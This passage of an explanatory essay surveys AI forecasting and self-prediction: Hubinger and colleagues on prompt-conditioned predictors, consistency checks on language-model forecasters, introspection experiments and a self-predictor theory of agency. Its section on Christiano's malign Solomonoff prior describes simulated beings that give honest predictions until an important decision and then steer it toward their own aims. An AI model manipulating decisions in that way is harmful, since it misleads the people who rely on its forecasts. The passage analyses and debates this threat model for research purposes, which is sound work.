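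Hubinger and colleagues don't describe these credences as self-locating, and most of them are superficial in Adlam's sense, because a given bulletin has one author in each possible world. That changes if the bulletin appears once on a website and the operators paste it into a thousand prompts, because the same input then occurs in 1,001 places in one world. Under Elga's principle, the model would be almost certain that it is reading a prompt.

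Whether this should affect the forecast depends on what the model has learned to predict. It may predict any stream of data that matches its input, in which case it must infer which stream it is in. Or it may predict only what would follow the text if the text appeared in its training data. A model of this second kind can identify its input as a prompt and still give the forecast its operators want. Hubinger and colleagues hope for this kind, and suggest labelling training text with its true date and web address to help the model identify real sources. They are unsure which kind ordinary training produces.

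### Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that even an ideal predictor's predictions might be shaped by manipulative agents. His argument concerned the Solomonoff prior, the version of algorithmic probability that Solomonoff induction uses. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

The Solomonoff prior gives weight to short programs however long they take to run, so a program that simulates a whole universe can have a high weight if that universe has simple rules. Some simple universes will produce intelligent beings. These beings may realize that people elsewhere use the prior to make decisions, and that anything written in an easily specified part of their own universe counts as the output of a short program. They could then simulate those people and write correct predictions of their observations,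 so that the program keeps its weight as evidence comes in. When an important decision arrives, the beings would write whichever prediction serves their own aims.

A predictor that uses this prior therefore gives some credence to its next observation coming from inside such a simulation. To estimate how much, Xu considers the Game of Life, whose very short rules determine whether each cell on a grid lives or dies based on its neighbours. Xu guesses that specifying the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a place to read the output takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

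The beings can offset part of this disadvantage by ignoring most other universes. Xu supposes that they care about between one in a million and one in a billion of them, those whose version of the prior favours their program, and roughly one decision in a thousand. This multiplies their weight in those decisions by between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. On these figures alone, a program that describes our universe directly would still have an advantage of about 90 bits. Xu points out that 16 bytes is tiny beside the million or so bytes of observations that would lie behind such a decision, but the outcome depends on how many of those bytes the direct program must encode and the simulators' program can omit.

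Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains where a saving in bits could come from. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer someone uses to make decisions. Its data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program must therefore use bits to specify that the data come from a decision maker on an inhabited planet. The simulators simulate only decision makers, so their program gets most of this information without extra bits. Wyeth, who had previously rejected Christiano's argument, now says it depends on whether this saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the simulators' universe, and can't tell which is larger.

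### Objections, and the debate since 2025

Müller argues that one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, because a program needs extra bits to specify when a pattern breaks off. The same reasoning seems to count against a program that gives honest predictions and then manipulative ones. Xu answers that the beings inside the program choose the moment themselves, so the program needn't specify it. If that is right, it also weakens Müller's argument, since a short program could contain someone who decides to break the pattern. Wyeth thinks part of the objection survives, because a full account of the simulation must still specify the moment of interference, and moments that are easy to specify become rare over time. A predictor should therefore gradually learn that nobody is interfering, though perhaps only after many years.

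Another objection is that simulators with different aims would cancel one another out. Xu replies that one especially simple universe might dominate, or that a hundred rival groups might each have a 1 per cent chance of interfering.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises the problem that the simulators must understand the prior's users well enough to control them, using less computing power than it takes to use the prior. One reader replied that such gaps in computing power are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. This shows that a gap is possible, but not that these simulators would have one.

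Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators would have to evolve quickly in a simple universe, have vast computing power and care a great deal about universes they can never visit. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor on its list by a limited number of bits. Another commenter objected that a manipulative program can stay within this limit by choosing its mistakes carefully. It might need only one serious mistake, and an allowance of 100 bits, for example, would let a predictor give the true outcome a probability of only one in a thousand ten times.

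Neither side in that exchange had a formal proof. The argument also concerns an idealized procedure that no computer can run, so it is weak evidence about how likely a trained language model is to behave this way. The version by Hubinger and colleagues is more plausible because it requires only one universe and AI systems that can write.

### Does a forecast equal its expected later value?

Language models also fail much simpler tests than these. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models related questions in separate runs and checked whether the answers fitted together. One of their ten checks corresponds to the expected-value form of the reflection principle. If F is the model's forecast, P an event and Q something it might learn first, then

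$$F(P) = F(P \mid Q)\,F(Q) + F(P \mid \text{not } Q)\,\big(1 - F(Q)\big)$$

The bridge program's forecasts after each possible reading of the traffic counter averaged 0.4, so a model that gave those figures but forecast 0.5 now would fail the check. The check tests only what the model now forecasts on the supposition that Q is true, not what it will forecast once it has learned Q.

Paleka and colleagues measure each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. They count an inconsistency as a failure if it is at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The table shows three of the checks for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and how closely inconsistency tracked the average Brier penalty across all the forecasters they tested. The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting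 websites, and the second is for questions based on news articles.

| Check | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| P, times Q given P, equals both together | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Forecast equals its expected later value | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

Consistency about conditional probabilities was a good guide to accuracy, but the expected-value check was a poor one. A forecaster who answers "50 per cent" to every question passes that check perfectly. A second measure of inconsistency raised the check's correlation with accuracy to 0.77 on the website questions but only to 0.06 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent. The answers improved on the checks the program used, but not reliably on other checks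 or in accuracy.

Later models do better on easy consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested gave highly consistent probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes and to outcomes that imply one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which used stock market forecasts, found that incoherence grew as the logical relations became more complex, even for models that were coherent on simpler tasks.

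*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, which is the same equation as the expected-value check. Two models satisfied it to within about 2 percentage points on average. The other five models' errors persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, so an operator can't remove them by averaging many runs. The errors also varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

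Some evidence suggests that repairs can now improve accuracy too. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), researchers collected a model's reasoning along with its answers to a group of related questions, and used both to reconcile the answers. This made the forecasts more consistent and more accurate. The earlier program had adjusted the numbers without considering the reasons behind them, which may explain the difference. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also cites research from the same year that repeatedly sampled from models' predictions and found that the models violated a martingale property, the requirement that beliefs have no predictable drift. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, reduced the violations.

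### Can a model predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether language models have any special advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They asked a model questions such as "If you received this prompt, would your answer be an even number?", and then ran the model on the prompt in a separate session to check its prediction. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

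Researchers fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. This raised the accuracy with which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted itself from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on kinds of task it hadn't seen in training. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first one. If a model predicts itself only from what it has learned about its past behaviour, the second model should predict the first equally well. But every model predicted itself better than other models predicted it. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama 70B's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

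In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour through further training, without telling it about the change. Its predictions about itself shifted to match the new behaviour, possibly because the model partly computes its answer to the imagined prompt and then extracts the property it was asked about. This would resemble the bridge program running its own simulation to find its noon forecast.

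The ability was narrow. Models did badly on questions about long outputs, such as stories. The training also didn't help them with related tasks like coordinating with copies of themselves, a skill an agent would need in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers also disagree about what the advantage shows. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that another model may do worse simply because it differs from the model it is predicting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. On this explanation, a model predicts itself well as one twin might predict the other, without observing its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a report counts as introspection only if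 it comes from monitoring the process that produces the behaviour, and fine-tuning might instead teach the model facts about itself that it later recalls.

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger. This held for models that produce no written reasoning before they answer, so access to private written reasoning can't fully explain the advantage. Neither study directly repeats Binder and colleagues'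 experiment, because both used different tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

For forecasting, the size of a model's advantage at predicting itself may matter more than the source, because the predictions are no less accurate if the advantage comes only from the model resembling itself. But even after training, GPT-4o was wrong about half the time on questions as simple as what the second letter of its answer would be.

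### Language models as predictors of themselves

In 2026, some AI safety researchers argued that language models are best seen as predictors of themselves. In their view, a model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to interact with people. This requires it to anticipate what people expect of it, so it has to represent itself. Once its outputs affect the world, its predictions about itself start to become self-fulfilling.

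On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, "I will pick up the glass" is an action if believing it leads me to pick up the glass. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as "I will have had enough water." "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it will happen whatever I do, and "I will freeze" isn't a goal if I don't expect to freeze. The theory doesn't need a separate utility function to describe what the agent wants.

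Proponents admit that these definitions have problems. If an action is anything that becomes more likely when I believe it will happen, then having had enough water counts as an action, though it is a result of drinking. They suggest counting as actions only the smallest set of beliefs through which the others take effect. The definition of a goal also leaves out people who pursue something they think unlikely, such as a child who dreams of an Olympic medal. In practice, a model that represents itself representing itself must also stop at some level, so it has to rely on a rough picture of what it will do.

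A deeper problem is that accuracy can't explain which action a self-predictor takes. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "yes" as its next word and then picks the word at random with that probability. It will say "yes" 70 per cent of the time, so its forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a forecast of 0.2 would have been too. Hubinger and colleagues identified this problem for a model that knows it is continuing its own text. Joyce's account of Anna avoids it because Anna becomes more confident that she will stay at home as staying seems more attractive. A language model would need something similar, and the proponents suggest that training leaves it with lasting biases towards certain beliefs about itself. They don't yet have a mathematical theory of how those biases work, and without one it is hard to say how the biases differ from the preferences that their account was supposed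 to replace.
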